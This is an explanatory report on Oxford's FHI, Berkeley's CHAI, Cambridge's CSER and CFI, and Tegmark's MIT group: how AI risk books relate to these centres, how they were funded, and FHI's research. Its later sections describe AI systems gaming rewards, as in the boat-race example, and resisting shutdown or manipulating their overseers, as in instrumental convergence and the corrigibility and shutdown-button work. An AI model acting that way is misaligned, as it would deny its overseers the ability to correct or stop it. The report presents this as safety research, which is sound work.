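# University centres built around the authors of AI risk books: Oxford, Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT

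## The books, their authors and the five centres

Between 2014 and 2020, six authors published widely read books on how humanity's growing technological power could go badly wrong. Most of the books were mainly about AI that people might fail to control. Five of the six authors had founded, led or joined a university research group on the same subject. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Stuart Russell leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Martin Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which also has a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Max Tegmark runs a research group at MIT. The sixth, the science writer Brian Christian, was a visiting scholar at Berkeley.

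Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, and also the research on that problem. A programmer has to give the system some measure of success, and the measure usually leaves something out. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It outscored human players without ever finishing the course.

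A boat in a game is harmless, but in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described the same mistake in a machine far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, and it might want the atoms in their bodies as material. It need not be evil to do any of this. Bostrom claims that most goals would end the same way if the machine were capable enough to achieve them fully, so somebody has to find a goal that is truly good for people and then work out how to build it in. His argument depends heavily on whether a machine could become that capable, and on whether the goals engineers actually give to machines resemble a random draw from all possible goals. Readers who doubt either point tend to find the paperclip example unpersuasive.

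An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count, even if everyone survived it. Badly aligned AI is one possible existential risk, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so a centre for existential risk and a centre for alignment can have quite different staff.

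### The six books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most abstract of the books. Bostrom, a philosopher, examines how machines might overtake human intelligence, why the first such machine could decide everyone's future, and why the obvious ways of controlling it might fail. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark, a physicist, covers similar ground for a wider audience. The title refers to life that can redesign its own body as well as its mind, and much of the book describes possible futures, good and bad.

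Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, covers AI alongside climate change, biotechnology and space travel in *On the Future* (2018). Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) focuses on AI. He thinks that AI researchers went wrong at the start by building machines to optimise fixed objectives, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher who trained in computer science, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with unaligned AI the largest single contributor at one in ten. These figures are Ord's own judgements, not the output of a model. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is the closest of the books to reporting. It follows working researchers, describes the boat race, and gives as much space to present-day failures, such as biased software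 for predicting reoffending, as to future ones.

### What a university centre is

A centre ranks below a department, and its status has mostly administrative consequences. The University of California, to which Berkeley belongs, describes a department as a unit that typically offers degrees up to the doctorate, has a chair and represents a well-established field. The university's *V. Research Units* describes a centre as a small unit that furthers research in one designated field. In *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), the university's governing board defined its larger research units as groups of faculty and students drawn mainly from several departments, and made their continuation depend on periodic review. UC Santa Barbara's *General ORU Information* bars these larger units from teaching courses for credit without special permission. The University System of Georgia's *Academic & Student Affairs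 Handbook* states that a centre is "not an autonomous structure" and is most often attached to a department or similar unit.

In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Open Philanthropy announced the grant that launched CHAI. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, became the largest donor to both CHAI and FHI. Russell's founding collaborators included a Berkeley psychologist and computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan, all of whom kept their posts in their own departments.

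The British centres followed their own universities' rules but depended on a host in much the same way. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and faculty members from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed its researchers. CFI began in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities (University of Cambridge, 2016), while CSER started under a humanities research centre. Both have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023.

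A university can therefore set up a centre quickly, around one or two people, for a subject that has no degree course. But the centre depends on outside funding, and its doctoral students must belong to a department. The centre also needs its host's goodwill, which FHI lost some years before it closed in April 2024.

Tegmark's group is a research group of the kind that science professors ordinarily run, rather than a centre in this sense, and it needed no launch.

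### Which came first

| Group | Began | Book | Published | Author's position | Years from group to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Bostrom, founding director | 9 |
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | *The Precipice* | 2020 | Ord, researcher | 15 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | *On the Future* | 2018 | Rees, co-founder | 6 |
| CFI, Cambridge | Announced 2015, opened 2016 | None of the six | – | – | – |
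| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Russell, leader | 3 |
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | Christian, visiting scholar at the university | 4 |
| Tegmark's group, MIT | No launch date | *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Tegmark, head | – |

Wherever the table has two dates, the centre is older than the book, so the university didn't build it in response to the book's success. The dates don't show that each centre produced its book, which would take evidence about how the author wrote it. That evidence is fullest for *Superintelligence*.

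### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

FHI opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, and in its first years it had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, work funded by the European Union. According to Anders Sandberg's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), they had talked about the dangers of AI for years without making the subject a core part of their academic work. Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, warned that the report would not be unbiased.

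In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, planning one chapter on AI. He found that the risks from self-improving machines were much deeper than he had expected, and the chapter grew into a research project and then a separate book. An FHI study group on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, discussed the work in progress and also wrote its own papers.

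FHI had already reorganised itself around AI by the time the book was published. In January 2011 it held its first AI conference, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and circulated an early manuscript to attendees. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, gave a talk. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the informal poll of views on machine intelligence that they took at the conference. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, and hosted more AI conferences in December 2012 and September 2013.

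The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, puts the start of the book in the early 2010s, when interest in AI was reviving. Sandberg's date of 2009 is more likely, because he was there at the time and a manuscript fit to circulate in January 2011 must have taken a while to write. The difference matters a little, because a start in 2009 means Bostrom was not reacting to the neural-network successes that set off the AI boom in 2012.

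FHI mainly gave Bostrom time and company. Ough describes an institute with no teaching duties and, over the years, less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic forms. Spending five years on one book would be hard to defend in a department that counts journal articles. Bostrom meant the book as research as well as a warning. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said the aims included drawing attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in history, and making some progress on the problem itself.

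### The other centres

*The Precipice* came out of FHI too. Ord was one of Bostrom's early hires, and parts of the book are based on work done there. In 2019, for instance, Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to set an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards could wipe out humanity. The limit is low enough to make human activity the greater danger, which is a central point of the book. Sandberg calls *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, though Rees had published *Our Final Century* in 2003.

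At Berkeley, too, the research came before the book. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported CHAI's launch and pointed to a new paper by Russell and colleagues on machines that learn a person's goals by observing them. This idea, the technical starting point for *Human Compatible*, was in print three years before the book. Russell's book is best read as a public account of a research programme already under way.

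Cambridge is different because a book did come before the centre, though not the one in the table. According to CSER (2021), the centre began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, started talking about global catastrophes. They then met Rees, whose *Our Final Century* was almost a decade old by that time. The three announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. *On the Future* continues a line of thought that Rees had begun long before CSER existed.

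The groups also shared people, so a book from one could matter to another. Russell gave the keynote address at the conference in Oxford in September 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. When he launched CHAI in 2016, he borrowed Bostrom's phrase for the work ahead, "the essential task of our age". In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER announced CFI as a stand-alone centre that grew from a proposal developed partly at CSER. CFI had branches at three other universities. The people behind it named Bostrom head of the Oxford branch and Russell head of the Berkeley branch in a news release published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. *Superintelligence* appeared nine years after Bostrom's own institute was founded, but before CHAI and CFI.

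### What a book could do for a centre

A book might determine what a centre works on, attract recruits, or bring in money. These effects are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

FHI's agenda shows the clearest link to a book, but it changed while Bostrom was writing, not after publication. CHAI had a list of research topics in 2016, before there was a book to take it from. CFI opened with projects on autonomous weapons, transparent algorithms and AI's effects on democracy, a range that owes little to any one of the six books. In *Max Tegmark*, a profile on FLI's website, Tegmark describes the MIT group's aim as turning opaque neural networks into systems that people can understand, so that they can prove a powerful AI safe. That aim is far narrower than the scope of *Life 3.0*.

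Recruitment is harder to attribute to a book, because that would require evidence that people read it and then applied. Open Philanthropy expected CHAI's existence to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it, and expected long-term funding to help Russell hire, but both are effects of having a centre. An author's fame can also put scientists off. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of CSER's earliest postdocs, worried at first that outsiders would dismiss the centre as a vanity project, another way for Rees to publish books.

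The evidence that a book brought in money is strongest at Oxford. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk, who praised the book in public, soon became a donor. But machine learning was advancing fast then, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, so some of that money might have come anyway. At Berkeley, *Human Compatible* cannot have brought in the launch grant, which came three years before the book. Open Philanthropy said it chose Russell for his seniority, reputation and commitment to the problem. The only book it mentioned was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell co-wrote, which a large share of AI students use to learn the subject.

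## Who paid for the centres and on what terms

Private donors paid for most of the work at FHI, CHAI and CFI, and one foundation, Open Philanthropy, eventually supplied the bulk of the money at FHI and CHAI. The terms depended on the type of funding. A project grant must be spent on a stated piece of research, while a centre can spend an unrestricted gift as it chooses. Core funding keeps a centre running on an agreed theme for a fixed number of years, after which the centre has to find new funding.

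### Oxford

James Martin's founding money reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university. Sandberg puts it at £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, less than £200,000 a year. The school added £1.2m for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor topped that up with £225,000. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9m between 2013 and 2016. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

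By Sandberg's count, the Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016, Amlin about 20 per cent, and private donors together about 20 per cent. Those shares total about 100 per cent but omit the European Union's money for research on human enhancement and the large grants that FHI won from 2015, so the Martin School's true share must have been smaller.

Sandberg recalls that FHI's reliance on small grants meant staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He quotes an online comment in which someone on FHI's side complained that the institute had to chase academic grants because it lacked unrestricted money, and that donors might then think less of it for working on such scattered topics. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and Sandberg acknowledges that a fair amount of that research may have served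 the grants more than the institute's own aims.

Amlin brought FHI a problem from its own business. Insurers relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so an error in one model might hit all of them at once and set off something like the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. FHI and Amlin studied the biases and shared assumptions involved and produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. An institute with more unrestricted money would probably have left the problem to somebody else.

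FHI's income started to rise in 2015, after *Superintelligence*, when FHI researchers won $1.8m in FLI's first round of research grants, funded largely by Elon Musk. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, awarded €2m for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions gives little guidance. Each award was roughly the size of the Martin School's whole first round of funding, but both were still for agreed projects.

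By contrast, Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI provided £1,620,452 in general support (Open Philanthropy, 2017). FHI was then taking in and spending about £1m a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict. It planned to add £1m of the gift to its reserves of about £327,000 and spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's spending in the bank, a director can offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a pending grant, or keep a researcher on between grants.

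The foundation's reasons for the grant are the best evidence that a centre received money because of a book. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI up to then. He saw the chance that the grant might increase Bostrom's output as one of its key benefits. The foundation also valued FHI's joint technical work with Google DeepMind.

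Open Philanthropy's reservations concerned Bostrom too. Much of FHI's most influential work seemed to be his own, which other donors already funded, and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Doubling the budget might therefore add much less than double the value. Open Philanthropy also thought FHI's technical proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", although it expected recent hires to help.

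Open Philanthropy nevertheless committed much more a year later. Sandberg gives the 2018 award as £13.3m and describes it as the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had received until then. But in *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy describes a series of awards totalling up to £13,428,434 over three years. It had committed $12,250,810 (roughly £9m) and made the rest conditional on successful hiring.

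This money was only partly unrestricted, although Sandberg calls it unrestricted. The foundation named three fields: AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's term for the study of what most affects humanity's long-term future. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity staff and FHI's group on AI governance. The fields were wide enough for FHI to choose its own questions, but the money was mainly for recruitment. The award came to at most about £4.5m a year, more than four times FHI's spending in 2017. FHI could spend that much only by hiring quickly, and much of the grant stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

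Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4m. They include $939,263 for doctoral places and $3,121,861 in 2021 for programmes for early-career researchers. One grant, of $400,000 for administration and operations, went through a charity outside the university, Effective Ventures Foundation UK.

### Berkeley

Russell wouldn't announce CHAI until substantial money was in place, so the centre avoided the funding shortages FHI had experienced. Open Philanthropy provided that money in August 2016, giving $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Most of this earlier funding was already committed or soon would be.

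Open Philanthropy wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a centre to let researchers already working on the subject spend more time on it, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream AI. Its continuing study of how philanthropists had built earlier fields suggested that successful efforts had very often included new academic centres. It also funded the centre because it had confidence in Russell.

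The announcement has no list of reservations like the one for FHI, but the foundation estimated only a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. Russell thought the centre could use $1.5m to $2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year. The grant averaged $1.1m a year, below the low end of his first-year estimate.

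In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, including a revision in April 2024, to expand research and student training. That averages $2.4m a year, more than twice the earlier rate, so the foundation was presumably satisfied. However, its announcement of the renewal was only a few sentences long and included no assessment of CHAI's first five years.

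If a doctoral student costs $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and university overheads, and all the money went on doctoral students, the 2016 grant would pay for about 12 at a time and the 2021 grant for about 26. The real numbers would be lower, since postdoctoral researchers and staff need paying too. The $90,000 is a guess at a typical American figure and doesn't come from CHAI's accounts.

CHAI had more students than that in 2020–21, the last year of the first grant. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students that year. Other money must have covered many of them, at least in part. American doctoral students often combine a supervisor's grants with fellowships and paid teaching, so a centre can support more people than its own budget would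 cover.

Even so, CHAI depended heavily on one donor. Donation totals up to June 2022 appear in *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Open Philanthropy had given over $17.1m, the Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 95 per cent of the three sums combined. The totals exclude the Leverhulme Trust, FLI and DARPA, but Open Philanthropy's share would still be more than four-fifths if the amounts Russell had from them in 2016 were added.

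### Staff outside the university

Some of the money for CHAI went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) instead of Berkeley's accounts. BERI is a separate non-profit that hires people and buys services for university research groups. Open Philanthropy announced $403,890 for BERI in July 2017, explaining that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). BERI had already provided CHAI with web development and help with events.

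The arrangement later extended to research itself. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students told the foundation that engineering support would speed up their work. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of the foundation's grant record, lists a further grant of $705,000 in November 2019. Open Philanthropy then paid $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it, and announced $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. The five grants total almost $3m, on top of what the university received, although part of the first paid for BERI's own core staff.

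A professor who needs an engineer for six months can get one this way without creating a university post. The arrangement also means that CHAI's published grants understate what the centre cost, and that some people working there are not Berkeley employees. Russell's executive assistant, for example, is "embedded at CHAI and employed by" BERI, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

### Paying for the book as well as the centre

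In one case the same donor funded both a centre and publicity for its leader's book. Open Philanthropy gave $17,000 to Press Shop, a publicity firm, for expenses in publicising Russell's *Human Compatible*. None of the money went to Russell or the university. The book came out in October 2019 and the grant followed the foundation's support for CHAI that November, so the grant can't have influenced what Russell wrote. It was about 0.1 per cent of what the foundation gave CHAI directly.

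The grant matters more as evidence of what the foundation wanted. It had backed CHAI partly to make the subject respectable among AI researchers, and had praised Russell at the time as an effective communicator. A popular book served the same purpose with general readers. Founders Pledge also listed *Human Compatible* among CHAI's achievements in influencing policy and opinion, so these donors saw the book as part of the centre's purpose.

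The people who judged the grants often knew the centres well. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired in 2012, investigated the Press Shop grant, the $200,000 for CHAI and several of the grants to BERI. Beckstead, who investigated the two main grants to FHI and CHAI's renewal, had written a report on technological risks with Bostrom, Ord and others at FHI in 2014. It would have been hard to find a well-informed outsider in such a small field, but the overlap weakens any argument that a centre must be good because several funders chose it. Founders Pledge based its recommendation of CHAI on Open Philanthropy's expertise and deferred to Dewey on the technical research, so the recommendation was not an independent judgement. Founders Pledge also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. Critics also charge that such donors bias the research itself.

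### Cambridge

CFI had the longest guarantee of funding of any of the centres. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust awarded it £10m over ten years, which had to cover four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, gives the sum as just over $15m. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quotes Bostrom saying the grant would allow FHI to expand its own research, and Russell's $1.5m from Leverhulme in 2016 was about a tenth of the total. The grant was therefore also a small early source of money for two of the other centres.

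Huw Price, then CFI's academic director, described the grant in a philosophy newsletter as core funding. CFI divided its work into ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with one or more postdoctoral researchers. Some projects dealt with aligning AI with human values, others with democracy or the stories people tell about AI. A ten-year grant for a broad subject made this range of projects possible. But it provided only about £1m a year for ten projects and four universities, so each could have only a few people.

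CFI also won money for particular projects. The University of Cambridge reported a major grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for research on how different cultures imagine AI.

| Centre | Funder | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Martin School, first round | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | £0.19m |
| FHI | Martin School, second round | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | £0.4m |
| FHI | Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | £0.23m |
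| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4m | Three years from 2018 | Up to £4.5m |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m | Five years from 2016 | $1.1m |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $12.0m | Five years from 2021 | $2.4m |
| CFI and its branches | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Ten years from 2016 | £1m |

Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, provided its seed money. CSER later announced two more sponsors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and researched which causes to give to, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund for start-ups in New York. By June 2022 CSER had also received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Much of that fund's money comes from Tallinn.

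Since then CSER's researchers have also won grants from funders with no special interest in AI. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* includes one from the Academy of Medical Sciences for work on outbreaks of dangerous infectious diseases, and one from the Minderoo Foundation for a study of the knock-on effects of lethal humidity. A centre that studies many kinds of catastrophe can apply to medical and environmental funders. CHAI's subject is narrower, so it had fewer possible funders. In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give it substantial money soon.

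### MIT and public money

Tegmark's group had no founding grant. Its papers acknowledge funding from private and public sources, including the Rothberg Family Fund for Cognitive Science, the Foundational Questions Institute (a physics charity that Tegmark co-founded), and an institute for AI and physics funded by the US National Science Foundation. None of these exists mainly to reduce the risks of AI. The group could draw on them because its work on neural networks also counts as physics or cognitive science.

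The other centres had some public money early on, but seldom for alignment under that name. The European Union paid FHI to study human enhancement and later decision-making, and DARPA's $280,000 went to Russell's research before CHAI opened. Russell also applied for an NSF Expedition grant, worth roughly $7m to $10m over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because it was months away and the competition was stiff. The grant would have provided roughly as much per year as Open Philanthropy did at the time. CHAI's *About* does not list the NSF as a sponsor. It names Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

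In 2023, seven years after CHAI's launch, the NSF opened a programme specifically for AI safety. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, funds research on making systems that rely on machine learning safe. Open Philanthropy was a partner, so private funding continued alongside public money. Research teams win grants by open competition, which helps a professor in an ordinary department as much as one at a centre. The programme doesn't replace the kind of core funding that launched CHAI.

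### As the long grants run out

CFI's ten-year grant and CHAI's second five-year grant both end around 2026. There seems to be no public announcement of a new grant of similar size for either centre.

The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites donations from philanthropists and companies. It mentions branches at Imperial College London and Berkeley but no longer mentions one at Oxford. In its 2025 competition, the Leverhulme Trust awarded another £10m over ten years to a new AI centre led by Durham, according to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025). The Durham centre studies, among other things, how AI is changing images and language, which is closer to the Cambridge centre's work in the humanities than to alignment.

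Berkeley has continued to receive smaller sums. FLI gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its work with CHAI, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley* lists a $775,000 gift from Open Philanthropy in February 2025, which went to the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, instead of to the centre. Together, the two sums are less than half the 2021 grant's yearly average. CHAI is still active and invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) in June.

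Universities can often spend what remains of a grant after its original end date, so a centre doesn't close immediately when the grant ends. CHAI's professors would keep their departmental posts if its funding ended, but postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts, who did much of the work in CFI's projects, have no such protection.

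## What Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on

FHI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty and had no laboratory, but roboticists were still citing one of its experiments in 2025. Most of its AI research began with questions that philosophers could work on alone, such as whether a very intelligent machine would also have to be morally good. Its researchers turned some of these questions into mathematics, and eventually ran experiments on programs that learn to play video games.

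### From human enhancement to AI

By 2010 FHI was finishing its work on human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the academic debate had largely settled into fixed positions, and that AI and global catastrophes looked likely to matter more. Bostrom's growing chapter on AI also moved the institute in that direction.

FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical researchers. Armstrong had written a paper in 2010 on how to stop a machine from resisting its own destruction, and Dewey had published one in 2011 on how to give a machine values. FHI could therefore move into technical work without training anyone first.

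Some AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by presenting papers at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make the subject credible.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two claims behind much of this research. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

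Bostrom argues that a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and motivate anyone who does. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. The reply works only because his thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

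The instrumental convergence thesis, the general claim behind Bostrom's paperclip example, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who published it in 2008. Even a machine built to make just 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources if it gave up nothing to get them, because it could always use them to check its count once more.

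Bostrom allows for exceptions to the thesis. An agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, and one with equally powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile. The thesis is strongest for a single machine without serious rivals. FHI also studied how a competition to build such a machine might go.

### A race to build AI first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a successful rival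 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing adds se to its payoff. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. No team gains by changing its choice when these effects balance, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

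More teams and more enmity therefore make disaster likelier. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The less obvious result concerns information. With μ set at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
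| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to drop its precautions. Extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many competitors.

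The model is very simple, assuming that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that nobody learns anything during the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores for each new AI model have probably moved towards the riskier cases. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy, because it makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

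### Machines that accept being switched off

Much of FHI's technical work dealt with the risk that a machine's makers may not be able to switch it off, because almost any goal could give it a reason to stay in existence. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the guard first.

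Armstrong proposed altering the AI's utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. Suppose the AI expects a score of 100 if the explosives fail and 0 if they go off. Its makers add 100 to every outcome in which the explosives go off. Both possibilities are now worth the same to the AI, so it has no reason to tamper with the explosives, and its makers don't need to understand its goals in detail. But they must be able to read and edit the utility function, and Armstrong warned that an AI able to redesign itself might undermine the change.

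He then worked with three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. As a test case they looked for a utility function that would make an AI treat a shutdown button properly:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
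2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other AI systems only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the AI has a reason to block its shutdown button. If it is too large, the AI has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

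A version of Armstrong's indifference gives the AI the same expected score whether or not its shutdown button is pressed, but it fails in other ways. An AI writing software for construction machinery would not lower its score even slightly to make the machinery obey the button. It would also plan as though nobody would ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions.

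The institute's researchers also doubted that making a machine uncertain about its goal would be enough, because programmers could make mistakes in telling it how to resolve the uncertainty. Russell's group at Berkeley explored that approach in its off-switch game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) criticised the approach, showing that programming errors can remove the machine's incentive to obey. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) identified a related danger: a machine that learns its values from people may have a reason to manipulate what they teach it.

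Armstrong next worked with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The main example in their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

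Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates. They proved that a Q-learning program can learn, in the long run, to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, and that a simple modification gives Sarsa the same property.

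The proof assumes that the designers chose the right rewards and that the program keeps trying every action. MIRI welcomed the result as a new angle on corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), but the result covers only part of the problem. A robot that expects no more interruptions has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working.

### Learning from human intervention

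A program that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could kill someone. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could prevent every serious mistake during training. Three of the four researchers were at Oxford, and FHI and the Future of Life Institute paid for the work.

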